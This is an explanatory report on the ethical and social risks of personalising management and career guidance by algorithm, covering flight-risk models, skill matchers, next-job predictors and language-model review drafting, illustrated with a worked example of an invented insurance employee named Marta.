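# Personalised management and career guidance by algorithm: the ethical and social risks for employees

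## What does it mean to personalise management by algorithm, and how common is it?

Personalised management by algorithm is the use of software and data about individual employees to decide how to supervise each one, what training to offer and which jobs to steer them towards. Employers have long kept records of pay, absence, appraisal ratings and courses taken, but using those records across a whole workforce to treat people in the same job differently is more recent. The practice draws on people analytics and algorithmic management, which overlap but are distinct.

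People analytics is the analysis of data about employees to inform decisions about them. Giermindl, Strich and colleagues (2021), in *The dark sides of people analytics*, reviewed 66 academic papers on it and stress that the term refers to an approach to management, not a technology. They classify it by what the analysis produces. Descriptive analytics summarises what has happened, such as a department's absence rate. Predictive analytics gives the probability of a future event, such as a resignation, and prescriptive analytics also recommends an action. Giermindl and colleagues add autonomous analytics to these three established levels. At this fourth level, the system makes the decision, carries it out and notifies the employee.

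Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to do wholly or partly what managers used to do. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes even the collection of worker data that is never processed. Personalisation means treating employees differently based on data about each one, or predictions for each one. A rota program that gives everybody the same rotation of late shifts is therefore algorithmic management but not personalisation.

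Employers can personalise management style, development plans and career paths. Management style is how a manager supervises someone day to day, including how often they check the person's work, how they word feedback and how much coaching they give. A development plan sets out the courses, mentoring and projects a person will have over the next year or two. A career path is the sequence of jobs the firm steers someone towards. It may depend on a potential rating, which is a judgement of how far an employee could rise rather than how well they perform now.

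Suppose an invented employee, Marta, has settled motor claims at an insurer for four years and might become a team leader. With tailored supervision, software detects that she closes files quickly but that her customers call back more often than average, and it prompts her manager to go through two of her files with her every Thursday. The colleague at the next desk has no such meeting. A tailored development plan affects what she can do a year from now by recommending a course on complex injury claims and leaving out the one on supervising staff, because employees with records like hers have usually become technical specialists. Tailored career guidance puts a specialist post at the top of her list of internal vacancies and the team leader post far down it, while a middling potential rating keeps her off the list of future managers that the department head reads. Marta would notice the Thursday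 meetings at once and could ask about them, but she might never find out about the ranking.

### From uniform rules to AI-drafted reviews

Large employers traditionally aimed for consistency, with common pay grades, seniority rules and one appraisal form for everyone. These rules limited favouritism and made decisions predictable, but ignored real differences between people. In *Treating Employees Equally or Differently?*, Jing and Li (2021) contrast this standardised approach with individual treatment. In their view, firms increasingly depend on people with specific skills who are harder to manage.

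In INFORMS's *Predictive Analytics* (2013), the consultant Eric Siegel described an early example of prediction about every member of staff, at Hewlett-Packard (HP). From 2011, two HP analysts in Bangalore, Gitali Halder and Anindya Dey, assembled two years of data on salaries, raises, job ratings and job rotations, marked which employees had quit, and used the data to train a model. The model gave each of more than 330,000 employees a flight risk score, the estimated probability that they would resign within a set period. The analysts also found that promotions were associated with lower flight risk across HP as a whole, but in the team that managed salespeople's pay, employees with more promotions were more likely to quit unless they had also received a larger pay rise.

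The 40% of HP staff with the highest scores included 75% of those who would quit, almost twice what guessing would achieve. But if 20 in every 100 employees leave, the 40 with the highest scores will include 15 who leave and 25 who stay. HP estimated the potential savings at $300 million and said the scores had helped reduce turnover in its pay team of about 300 from 20% in some regions to 15%. Siegel reports no comparison group, so other causes may explain the fall. Only a few senior managers saw the scores, and most employees did not know they existed. Halder said the purpose was to make adjustments that would keep people, not to penalise them.

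By 2016 employers had begun to use similar data to set working hours. Giermindl and colleagues describe Percolata, a Silicon Valley firm whose software combined data from movement sensors with each shop worker's sales per customer. The software ranked the workers, chose the best mix of colleagues for every 15-minute slot and gave more hours to those with higher sales. Managers only had to press a button to send out the schedule.

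Software began to offer career guidance largely through internal talent marketplaces, which match a firm's employees to its vacancies, projects, mentors and courses. Large companies began to adopt them in the late 2010s. They typically rely on skills inference, in which software estimates a person's skills from job titles, documents or activity. Marketplaces show their suggestions to employees, unlike HP's scores, which were reserved for managers.

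Language models then extended automation to managers' conversations and documents. *A Brave New World of Human Resources Research* (Nyberg et al., 2025) draws on a 2024 summit with the heads of human resources at Fortune 500 companies to discuss AI in training, performance management, talent management and pay. Vendors now sell AI coaches, chat programs that advise employees on their development or managers on their staff. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported a survey of 1,000 managers by the firm Headway. It found that 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, 31% had consulted it about conflicts in their team, and 27% had used it to help write difficult conversations. In a similar survey a year earlier, 41% had used AI to draft or revise a review. The two questions were worded differently, so the lower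 figure does not necessarily mean that fewer managers are using AI for reviews.

A review drafted in this way is an automated assessment, meaning a score, rating, label or written judgement of an employee produced wholly or partly by software. How personal it is depends on the information the manager gives the software. A draft based on a year of Marta's case records is more closely tailored to her than one based on two lines of instruction.

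### The case for tailoring

In 2023 Huang et al. set out a theory of personalised human resource management, meaning programmes and practices that vary across individuals within an organisation. They call it the next generation of the field and class it among high-performance work practices, which researchers associate with better company results. Drawing on psychological theory, they argue that people differ in what motivates them and how they learn, so a single programme will suit some employees badly. They also argue that people do better where their characteristics fit those of the organisation, and that an employer can improve this fit by adjusting to each person. They therefore expect personalised practice to outperform standardised practice on productivity, flexibility, employees' view of the firm's personnel practices, the return on personnel spending and the firm's financial results.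 In their theory, advanced analytics and AI make tailored treatment feasible for a large workforce.

The paper is conceptual and tests none of this, so it has no data to support its prediction that tailoring works better than treating people alike. It also proposes that firms will adopt AI more readily for personnel tasks that need mechanical and analytical intelligence than for those that need intuition and empathy. The Headway figures fit poorly with that proposal, because managers had used AI for team conflicts almost as often as for reviews, and few management tasks need more empathy than handling conflict.

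### How many employers use such systems

The most detailed international figures come from an OECD survey of 6,047 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) analyses the results. The polling company Ipsos did the fieldwork between June and August 2024, according to *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026). Mid-level managers answered on behalf of workplaces with 20 or more people. The survey covered 15 uses of software: four for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them. A firm counted as an adopter if it used software in at least one of these ways.

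By that measure, 90% of US firms had adopted algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Firms differ much more in how they use the software than in whether they have adopted it, especially in evaluation.

| Use of software | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 uses | 90% | 79% |
| Any evaluation tool | 90% | 35% |
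| Rewarding good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Performance leaderboard | about 50% | 7% |
| Monitoring speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitoring content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |

In Japan, 11% of firms had an evaluation tool and 1% used software for sanctions. More than three-quarters of American firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms typically had three to five, according to Stan.

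Stan attributes the transatlantic gap to law and cites the OECD for that view. The OECD's own brief is more cautious. It notes that firms in most countries adopt fewer tools where the data are personal or the consequences serious, and gives regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and consultation between them as possible reasons. Some of the gap may also come from the method, since one manager may not know all the software a workplace uses, and managers in different countries may read the same question differently. But loose wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 67% to 4%.

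Sixty per cent of the managers thought that the software improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who used it had at least one concern. The most common concerns were that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%) and that they could not follow the software's logic (27%).

More recent figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, one of the European Commission's quick opinion surveys, published on 14 October 2026. It covers small and medium-sized enterprises and mid-caps, the companies one size up. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% already use AI or algorithmic management and a further 21% plan to. Nine in ten companies said people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions are fully automated. Although 49% do not trust such systems for decisions about staff, 75% believe the technology will improve job quality.

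Press accounts differ on how many companies use these systems to monitor performance and productivity. EUbusiness puts the figure at 36% of the companies interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) makes clear that the 36% refers only to companies that already use the technology. If so, about 15% of all the companies surveyed monitor performance in this way. The most common use, at 47% of adopters, is customer service, which may have nothing to do with managing staff.

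Such choices explain much of the disagreement between surveys. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) cites estimates that algorithmic management covers 42.3% of EU workers and 14.5% of firms, and attributes the difference to how the questions are worded and who answers them. The OECD researchers attribute their high totals to their broad definition.

None of these figures shows how many employers personalise management. The OECD's 15 uses do not include recommending a course, rating someone's potential, estimating flight risk or matching an employee to a vacancy. The nearest are setting targets and rewarding good performance, and a firm can do both without personalising, by applying one formula to everybody. An insurer that used every system in Marta's example except the one monitoring her files could have answered "no" to all 15 questions. The Eurobarometer leaves out the largest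 companies, which have the most internal vacancies to match and the most records to learn from. Neither survey would reliably pick up a manager who pastes notes into a chatbot on their own initiative. The prevalence of algorithmic career guidance is therefore unknown, and the OECD figures for evaluation tools are at best a rough indication of where employers already have data on their staff and routinely score them.

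### The dangers

Giermindl and colleagues listed six perils of people analytics. Their work was theoretical, and of the 66 papers they reviewed, 53 discussed opportunities and ten discussed risks, with only three of those ten examining the risks explicitly. The list is therefore a guide to what could go wrong, but not to how often it does. The sorting in the last column is not theirs.

| Peril | How it arises | Chiefly a matter of |
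|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling prophecies | The firm trains only those it expects to do well, and they then do better | Fairness |
| Path dependency | Models learn from past decisions and carry old patterns forward | Fairness |
| Reduced autonomy of employees | Fixed targets and automatic instructions replace employees' own judgement | Autonomy |
| Illusion of control, and reductionism | Managers take a few measurable traits for the whole of a person's work | Legitimacy |
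| Loss of transparency and accountability | Nobody can explain a decision or answer for it | Legitimacy |
| Erosion of managers' competence | Managers defer to the software and lose the ability to judge for themselves | Legitimacy |

Fairness here concerns who gains and who loses. If Marta's employer withholds the supervision course because of a mistaken forecast, she loses out, and her later lack of supervisory skill will seem to confirm the forecast. Autonomy is a person's ability to direct their working life by their own reasons, with real options and without manipulation. Giermindl and colleagues point out that people can leave an internet platform they dislike, whereas employees depend on their wages and may be unable to refuse to let their employer analyse their data. An assessment is legitimate if it deserves to be accepted, whether or not people accept it. Marta may accept her potential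 rating because she assumes that the software is objective, but her acceptance does not make the rating legitimate if her manager cannot explain how it was produced.

Some of the perils belong under more than one heading. Reductionism, for example, can lead a firm to promote or dismiss the wrong people, which is both poorly founded and unfair to them. Most of the perils also become more serious as the analysis becomes more powerful. A summary of last year's absences cannot change what happened, and a manager can still explain it. Predictions can be self-fulfilling, and at the autonomous level there may be no manager involved who could notice when they are.

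The list covers the firm and the individual employee but has little on employees as a group. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), two critics of existing EU rules, address part of this gap in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. They argue that algorithms which allocate tasks, assess performance and influence pay give employers more power than older forms of supervision could sustain, and that automated assessment creates new ways to deter trade union activity. They also argue that privacy law cannot deal with this, because a system can comply with every data protection rule and still set unreasonable targets.

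## How does a system turn an employee's records into advice about that employee?

Software that advises on employees collects records about each person, converts them into a form that a model can process, and produces a score, a ranking or a draft. A rule then turns that output into an action, such as alerting a manager or suggesting a course. Somebody also has to choose the model's target, which is what it should predict or achieve. In *AI in human resource management*, a working paper of the International Labour Organization, Berg and Johnston (2025) argue that how well a system works depends on its objective, its data and its programming. They note that most of the software comes from outside suppliers, typically as an add-on to services the firm already buys. A supplier may therefore have chosen the target before the employer starts using the product.

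### From records to numbers

The personnel file provides job codes, departments, pay grades, start dates and past positions. Performance software adds ratings, goals, feedback from colleagues and notes from one-to-one meetings, and the training system adds courses taken. A model can use these records as they are or with little preparation. For example, the system expresses Marta's tenure as 48 months and her promotions as a count, and each of these numbers is called a feature.

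Messages and documents need more processing. Microsoft says its People Skills service uses language models to build a skills profile for each employee from job titles, documents, emails, chats and meetings. The service refreshes the profile about every 30 days and uses only activity from the past 90 days, so a budget that Marta managed last year would not count unless she added the skill herself. It picks the closest entries from a fixed list of skills. In Microsoft's own example, someone who writes a document on front-end development might receive the tag "React" or "Angular", two specific programming tools, whether or not they have used either. Microsoft warns that the results may be weaker for soft skills and for frontline and field workers, who spend less time in its programs.

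A common way to identify skills in text is to compare embeddings. A language model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no overlap. *Semantic Synergy* (2025) compares each passage of a document with every skill in ESCO, the European Union's standard list of skills and occupations, and counts a skill as present if the similarity exceeds 0.35. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) applies a similar method to job advertisements, with a cut-off of 0.6 and a limit of five skills per sentence.

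The two cut-offs cannot be compared directly because the scores depend on the embedding model, but the designers chose the number in both cases. With a low cut-off, the system credits Marta with skills she lacks, and with a high one it misses skills she has.

Other products rely less on inference. According to Dayforce's *Where Skills Come From*, a 2026 guide to its career software, the program fills in the skills for each job from the job's title and description, while employees add their own. Workday is a large supplier of personnel software. According to its *Setup Considerations*, updated in March 2026, its software first suggests skills from the employee's current job profile, completed projects and previous jobs, then adds skills inferred by machine learning.

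### A classifier for flight risk

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories or gives the probability of each. To build one for flight risk, an analyst picks a past date, lists what the firm knew about every employee then, and marks each person 1 if they resigned in the following 12 months and 0 if not. Training finds the weights on that information that best reproduce the marks.

In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the model adds up the weighted features to get a total, z, and converts it into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose z starts at −2.0, two years without a pay rise add 0.8, and a new manager adds 0.6. An employee with neither has a 12% probability of resigning. Marta has both, so her z is −0.6 and her probability is 35%. If the insurer alerts the department head at 30%, her name appears on the list.

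Oracle's *How Voluntary Termination Is Predicted*, from the software company's 2024 documentation, describes a classifier of this kind. It models the differences between employees who left voluntarily and all other employees, then scores current staff. If many people in one job and department have left, those still there may get a higher score, so Marta's score could rise because her colleagues left.

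A system can also use survey answers as inputs. Workday's *Concept* page on attrition prediction, dated March 2024, lists five factors: whether employees would recommend the firm, whether they would stay if offered the same job elsewhere, whether they feel they are growing professionally, whether they answer the surveys at all, and how long they have worked there. Employees therefore cannot avoid the calculation by not answering. Workday reports that people who resigned had a response rate 15% lower than those who stayed.

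The model calculates each employee's risk of leaving but reports only averages for groups such as departments. Its labels are relative to the rest of the organisation. "Severe" means that a group's risk is in the top 10%, so a department could get that label even in a firm that hardly anyone leaves.

All these systems predict resignation, which matters to the employer because replacing people is expensive. The training data record the same 1 for someone who left for a much better job as for someone who left because of a bullying manager. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025), which presents a newer model, suggests that personnel departments could use its predictions either to prevent a departure or to prepare for it. Marta's 35% could therefore lead to a pay rise, or her manager could give the last place on a course to someone more likely to stay. Nyberg et al. point out that prediction is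 not explanation, so the score does not show whether a pay rise would change her mind.

### A matcher of people to roles

A matcher describes the employee and the role in the same terms and measures how well they fit. Suppose the insurer codes three skills in this order: SQL (a language for querying databases), budgeting and supervising. Marta's profile lists SQL and budgeting, so her code is (1, 1, 0). The team-leader role needs budgeting and supervising, so its code is (0, 1, 1).

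The software calculates the cosine similarity by first multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, which gives 1 because only budgeting appears in both. It then divides this sum by the product of the two lengths. Each length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √2 here, so the similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.50.

Marta has been training new analysts for a year. If the software finds this in her documents and infers a score of 0.8 for supervising, the sum of the products rises to 1.8 and the length of her list to √2.64, so the similarity becomes 0.78. If the insurer shows employees only the roles that score at least 0.6, she will see the team-leader job only if the software makes this inference, even though her ability is the same either way.

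| What Marta's profile records | Code | Similarity to team leader |
|---|---|---|
| SQL and budgeting | (1, 1, 0) | 0.50 |
| SQL, budgeting and inferred supervising | (1, 1, 0.8) | 0.78 |
| SQL only | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Budgeting only | (0, 1, 0) | 0.71 |

The last row shows that Marta could clear the 0.6 threshold by deleting SQL from her profile, because cosine similarity falls when a profile includes skills that the role does not need. She is unlikely to guess this, and suppliers usually advise the opposite. Workday, for example, tells employees that the more skills they enter, the more likely the software is to match them to openings.

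Real matching systems often use other formulas. *Describing Opportunity Marketplace*, a training course from the German business software company SAP, gives one in full for matching employees to projects, fellowships and internships inside their firm. Each required skill can earn up to one point: 0.25 if the employee has it, 0.25 if their level is high enough, 0.25 if they have marked it as a passion, and 0.25 if the employer has marked it as critical. The employee earns another point if the project's role is one of their stated target roles. The software divides the total by the number of required skills plus one, multiplies the result by 0.8, and adds 0.2 if the location fits.

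For example, a project in Marta's office might require budgeting and supervising, with neither marked as critical. If her records show budgeting at the right level but no target role, she scores 0.33. Recording supervising at the right level would raise this to 0.47, but naming team leader as her target role would raise it to 0.60. The formula therefore gives significant weight to what employees say they want. SAP recommends anything with a score above zero, and a remote project gets 0.2 for location alone, so a project's position in the list matters more than its inclusion.

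Employers can add filters of their own. By default, SAP recommends vacancies at the employee's current pay level and all higher levels, but an administrator can narrow this to one or two levels up. An employee who wants a less senior job, perhaps to care for a parent, would have to search for it. Oracle's *My Career Recommendations* describes a stricter rule in one part of its software, where open jobs appear when the employee is a 100% match with a career they have marked as a favourite. Employees can still search for jobs elsewhere.

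These formulas may involve no training. Their target is the employer's list of requirements, adjusted by weights that the supplier chose. To train a matcher, designers need examples of good matches, which are scarce inside a single firm. *Multi-View Graph Convolution Network for Internal Talent Recommendation Based on Enterprise Emails* (2025) describes a system that looks for employees who could replace someone who has left. It builds one network from the content of employees' emails, to capture what they do, and another from who writes to whom, to capture how they work. The study had no record of good replacements to learn from, so it treated employees with the same job title, role and level as good matches. The best version placed one of these matches among its top 100 suggestions in 40.9% of cases. The system favours people who resemble the person who left, which helps a department fill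 a gap, but it does not consider whether they would want the job.

### A model that predicts the next job

Career software can also draw on what other people did, most simply by calculating the percentage of moves from one job that led to another. According to Workday's 2022 *FAQ*, its Opportunity Graph divides the number of moves from job A to job B by the number of moves from job A to all other jobs in the firm. It does not count departures. Suppose that of 100 claims analysts who left that post, 50 resigned, 40 became technical specialists and 10 became team leaders. The screen would show 80% for technical specialist and 20% for team leader, but not that half the analysts had resigned.

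Workday states in the same FAQ that the graph neither predicts nor recommends an employee's next job. However, Workday's *Concept* page on its Career Path Builder, updated in October 2026, lists past moves as one of four sources of suggestions, under the name "Paths Taken by Others in Your Role". The other three are the employee's skills, the skills they are interested in, and paths the company has drawn up. The same percentages become a form of guidance once they appear as suggestions.

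More elaborate models use a person's whole career. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) describes an influential earlier one, CAREER, which its developers first trained on 24 million career histories from résumés. The model in *STEP* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026) converts each past job into an embedding and reads the jobs in order, updating a running summary of the career at each step. It also uses the years between jobs and, where the data include it, the person's highest level of education. A step called attention gives more weight to the parts of the career that help most with the prediction. The model then ranks the possible next jobs, which in the standardised data are the 3,007 occupations in ESCO.

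In training and testing, the right answer is the job the person actually took next, and a prediction scores better the higher it ranks that job. People take jobs because they want them, but also because a manager picked them, the firm closed their office or nothing else was available, and the record looks the same in every case. The job a person took next therefore doesn't represent anyone's interest in particular. If few claims analysts have become team leaders, the model will rank that job low for Marta, even if most claims analysts wanted it and would have done it well.

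Some researchers try to infer people's motives. *On Reasoning Behind Next Occupation Recommendation* (Dong, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a "reason" that summarises a person's preferences, based on their education and career so far. The model then uses this reason to predict their next occupation, which made predictions more accurate. But the data don't include people's true reasons, so the text is a guess at what Marta wants based on what she has done. If an employer showed it to her manager, the manager could easily mistake it for something she had said.

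Employers can use the software's settings to shape the advice in their own interest. In Career Path Builder, an administrator can rank suggestions mainly by seniority, so that the software offers moves one level up first and sideways moves only when those run out. To use SAP's machine-learning option for career suggestions, a firm needs at least 1,000 recorded job changes, which rules out most small employers.

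### A language model that drafts reviews or coaches

A supplier does not need to train a model on people's careers to build software that writes performance reviews. The software gives the employee's records and a description of the task to a general language model, which can already follow instructions. The instructions about what to produce take the place of a training target, and they differ widely between products.

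SAP's *Exploring AI-Assisted Features in Performance Management* describes a tool that writes comments to fit the rating a manager has given. When the manager opens an empty comment box, the tool suggests six topics based on the competency and the rating, then writes detailed comments on the one the manager picks, so the manager doesn't have to type anything. If a manager gives an employee two out of five for teamwork, the tool will write a plausible justification for that score, whatever the employee did that year. This mainly helps managers who are short of time.

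Workleap's *Prepare and write your reviews with the Review Agent* describes almost the opposite order. The agent first gathers goals, past reviews and agendas from one-to-one meetings, along with messages and work items from programs such as Slack, Outlook and Jira if the reviewer has connected them. It uses only information the reviewer is already allowed to see. It then drafts answers in the style of the reviewer's earlier reviews and flags those with little supporting evidence. By default it doesn't propose a rating, but it can set out the evidence for each plausible one. This comes closer to serving Marta's interest in an accurate review. But because the agent imitates her manager's style, she may not be able to tell which sentences her manager wrote.

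Oracle's *AI Agentic App* goes further and recommends changes to ratings. Managers use it to prepare for meetings where a firm compares ratings across teams, and its stated purpose is to align employees' ratings with "organizational targets". For example, an employer may require that at least 10% of staff fall in the lowest category. The app plots the manager's ratings against such a target distribution and recommends adjustments to individual ratings for performance, potential and "risk of loss". Oracle lists the records behind these recommendations, but does not say how much each record counts or whether the target distribution affects the recommendations.

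The records used to rate potential and risk of loss include comments from check-ins (regular talks between manager and employee) that express negative sentiment or concerns about workload, pay or career growth. Oracle does not separate the factors for the two ratings, so if Marta tells her manager that she has too many cases, her remark could contribute to a recommendation about her potential to advance. Managers can also email colleagues about each employee the agent identifies as a high risk of loss.

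Coaching products are less mature. Workday's *Sana Coach* already drafts reviews for managers and employees, but its web page lists leadership coaching as "coming soon". The page also advertises a 10% reduction in turnover among top talent. Workday's *Meet Talent Management Agent* (2026) promotes combining attrition signals, coaching conversations and drafted reviews as a way for managers to spot retention risk sooner. An employer that buys a coaching product to keep staff has little reason to have it tell Marta that a competitor pays more.

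### What the manager and the employee see

Employees see most of the system where it relies on their input. In Microsoft's service, they can edit and confirm their inferred skills, choose how to share them, or opt out of inference. According to Microsoft's *People Skills*, managers can view the skills of individual team members, while personnel analysts see totals. Microsoft states that the service is not designed for performance management or employment decisions, but a manager who has read Marta's profile may still have it in mind when choosing a team leader.

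Workday keeps a saved career path private until the employee shares it. The manager then receives a notification and an analysis of how well the employee's skills match. Workday has separate permissions for viewing one's own estimated skill levels and for viewing other people's, so an employer could presumably let someone see other people's levels but not their own.

Assessments tend to stay with managers. SAP's performance insights give a manager a summary of an employee's strengths, achievements and areas for improvement. The manager can print the summary separately but cannot save it on the review form. The summary may therefore influence Marta's rating without appearing in the review she receives.

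Suppliers publish much more about the data their systems use than about how the systems weight it. SAP gives the exact formula for projects, but for its machine-learning recommendations it lists only the data used. Workday says its skills library draws on customers' contributions, public data and purchased data, but does not name the purchased datasets, and customers cannot view or export a list of the skills in the library. Microsoft measures quality by how often employees confirm or reject the skills it suggests, but its guidance gives no rates. Even the data used can be hard to identify. In a post on Oracle's customer forum, *in 25D AI Assist for employees in performance is now available*, Toni (2025) asked which data the software uses to draft employees' comments on their own performance, because Toni had found published details only for the managers' version.

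## How accurate are automated assessments of individual employees?

Accuracy depends on reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measure gives the same result. A rating of Marta's potential would be unreliable if it changed with the manager who gave it or the day the software ran. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what matters for the decision, which here is how well she would do in a more senior job. A reliable measure may still be invalid. Anyone who counts the files Marta closes each week will get the same number, but that number is weak evidence of how well she would supervise other people.

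### How much of a rating comes from the rater

Researchers usually measure job performance by asking a supervisor to rate it, so it matters whether another supervisor would give the same rating. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees' overall performance. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement about who is better and by how much, and 0 means no relationship. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.52 implies that two supervisors will disagree about which of two randomly chosen employees is better roughly one time in three.

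Newer estimates are higher. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argue that the older figures are too low because they include raters who did not supervise the employee directly. In 22 samples where both raters were direct supervisors, the average correlation was 0.65, or 0.60 when the ratings came from a firm's normal operations rather than from research. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) also reports 0.65, from 132 samples, but 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others. Even at 0.65, two supervisors would disagree more than a quarter of the time about which of two randomly chosen employees performs better. The lower figure for managers matters for ratings of employees' potential, which are meant to predict success in the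 jobs where supervisors agree least about performance.

*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) examines why raters disagree, using two datasets of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. Having seven raters per person made it possible to separate what the raters agreed on from what was peculiar to each one. The raters' personal tendencies, such as general strictness, accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one dataset and 53% in the other. The managers' performance accounted for only 21% and 25%, and most of the rest was random error.

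Seeing different parts of the job does not seem to be the main reason that raters differ. Scullen and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the rater was a boss, a peer or a subordinate. However, two bosses can also see different things. A supervisor who handles complaints about Marta's files learns things that one who sits beside her does not. The figures from Scullen and colleagues probably understate how much a boss's rating reflects performance, since Viswesvaran and colleagues found that supervisors agree with each other more than peers do.

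A model trained on managers' ratings inherits some of these faults. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of employees, but systematic ones remain. If the head of Marta's office is unusually strict and the data include office location, the model will learn to predict lower performance for everyone who works there. Testing the model against other ratings from the same managers would not expose the problem, because the model would score well for reproducing their habits. Performance accounts for only a quarter of the variation in ratings like those Scullen and colleagues studied, so even a model that measured performance perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with them, the square root of that share.

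### The arithmetic of flight risk

Resignations are easier to verify than performance, but most warnings that an employee will resign can still be wrong. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 will resign within a year. Its model correctly flags 70% of the leavers and wrongly flags 15% of the stayers. It flags 70 leavers and 135 stayers, so only 34% of the 205 people flagged will leave. This happens because stayers greatly outnumber leavers, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false warnings.

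The flag is still informative, since a flagged employee is more than three times as likely to leave as the average employee, and only 30 of the 795 people without a flag will leave. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the flag is. The model classifies 83.5% of employees correctly, but a model that predicted that nobody would resign would be right about 90% of them.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many employees leave, even if the model correctly flags leavers and wrongly flags stayers at constant rates.

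| Leavers per 1,000 employees | Flagged, and leave | Flagged, but stay | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | about 143 | 80% |
| 100 | 70 | 135 | 66% |
| 200 | 140 | 120 | 46% |

Whether this many errors is tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Suppose that replacing a leaver costs $30,000, and that a $3,000 pay rise would persuade one in three would-be leavers to stay. Giving the rise to all 205 people costs $615,000 and keeps about 23 of them, which saves about $700,000 in replacement costs. The firm gains about $85,000 even though most of the flags are wrong, and the 135 people it flagged by mistake are better paid. If the rise persuades only one in five, the saving falls to $420,000 and the firm loses money. The result therefore depends on the treatment effect, meaning the difference an action makes to a person's outcome, which a flight-risk model does not estimate.

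If the firm instead uses the list to decide who misses a training course, the 135 employees on it who stay lose training they would have used. They bear most of the loss, and no budget records it. A year later, the firm can see that they stayed, but not how they would have used the training. Missing the course may even have prompted some of the others on the list to resign.

The same score can therefore justify one action and not the other. With the figures above, a pay rise is worth offering when the probability of leaving, multiplied by one-third of $30,000, exceeds $3,000, so the probability must be above 30%. Suppose that a course costs $2,000 and is worth $5,000 to the insurer if Marta stays, but nothing if she leaves. The course is worth offering if her probability of leaving is below 60%. At her score of 35%, the insurer should offer her both, even if it considers only its own interests.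 These calculations assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 35 of every 100 people with a score of 35% resign.

HP's model scored real employees. If 20% of staff leave, its high-risk group, described earlier, includes about 31% of those who stay, roughly twice the error rate in the example above.

Developers trained and tested many published attrition models only on an artificial dataset that IBM created as a demonstration, with 1,470 fictional employees, of whom 237 leave. A high score on these data shows that an algorithm can find the patterns IBM's staff put there, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm can predict resignations at a real firm, where people may leave because a competitor has just opened an office nearby. Even a model that predicted no resignations would be right for 84% of the fictional employees. It would be more convincing to train a model on one year's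 records, predict the next year's resignations at the same firm and report how many of the employees flagged as likely to leave stayed.

### Language models as assessors

Language models can score written work or a manager's comments without special training. *Taking It Easy* (Speer, Perrotta and Kordsmeyer, 2024) reports an early test, run in March 2024, on 5,203 appraisals from six sources. Expert readers scored the comments in 1,043 of these appraisals, and GPT-4's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84. GPT-4's scores correlated with the managers' own numerical ratings at 0.61, and the experts' scores did no better, at 0.60. Both the model and the experts could tell how favourable a comment was, but managers' comments do not always match their ratings. In the two datasets taken from companies' actual annual reviews, GPT-4's correlation with the managers' ratings was only 0.49 and 0.44.

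Newer language models can outperform people at judging a piece of written work. *From Text to Insight* (2026) compares several of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with human raters on 744 pieces of knowledge work, using the consensus of a separate expert panel as the standard. The best models' ratings had a correlation of up to 0.62 with the experts' consensus, compared with 0.50 for the combined ratings of the human raters. The newer models also showed little halo effect, while GPT-4 was more prone to letting one good or bad quality influence its judgement of all the others. Each rating covered a single text, a much narrower task than assessing an employee's work over a year.

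Behaviour in conversation is harder to score. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports a test where experts and a language model rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of practice, agreement between two experts was only 0.45 to 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. It could therefore replace one of them without making the ratings less consistent, but luck would still have a large effect on a person's rating.

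*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) provides evidence on when a model does better than a human rater. Rilke and Sliwka first asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They told it to give the lowest mark to the worst 20%, but it gave that mark to only 0.2%. Human managers also tend to avoid the bottom of the scale, and Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this leniency from its training text.

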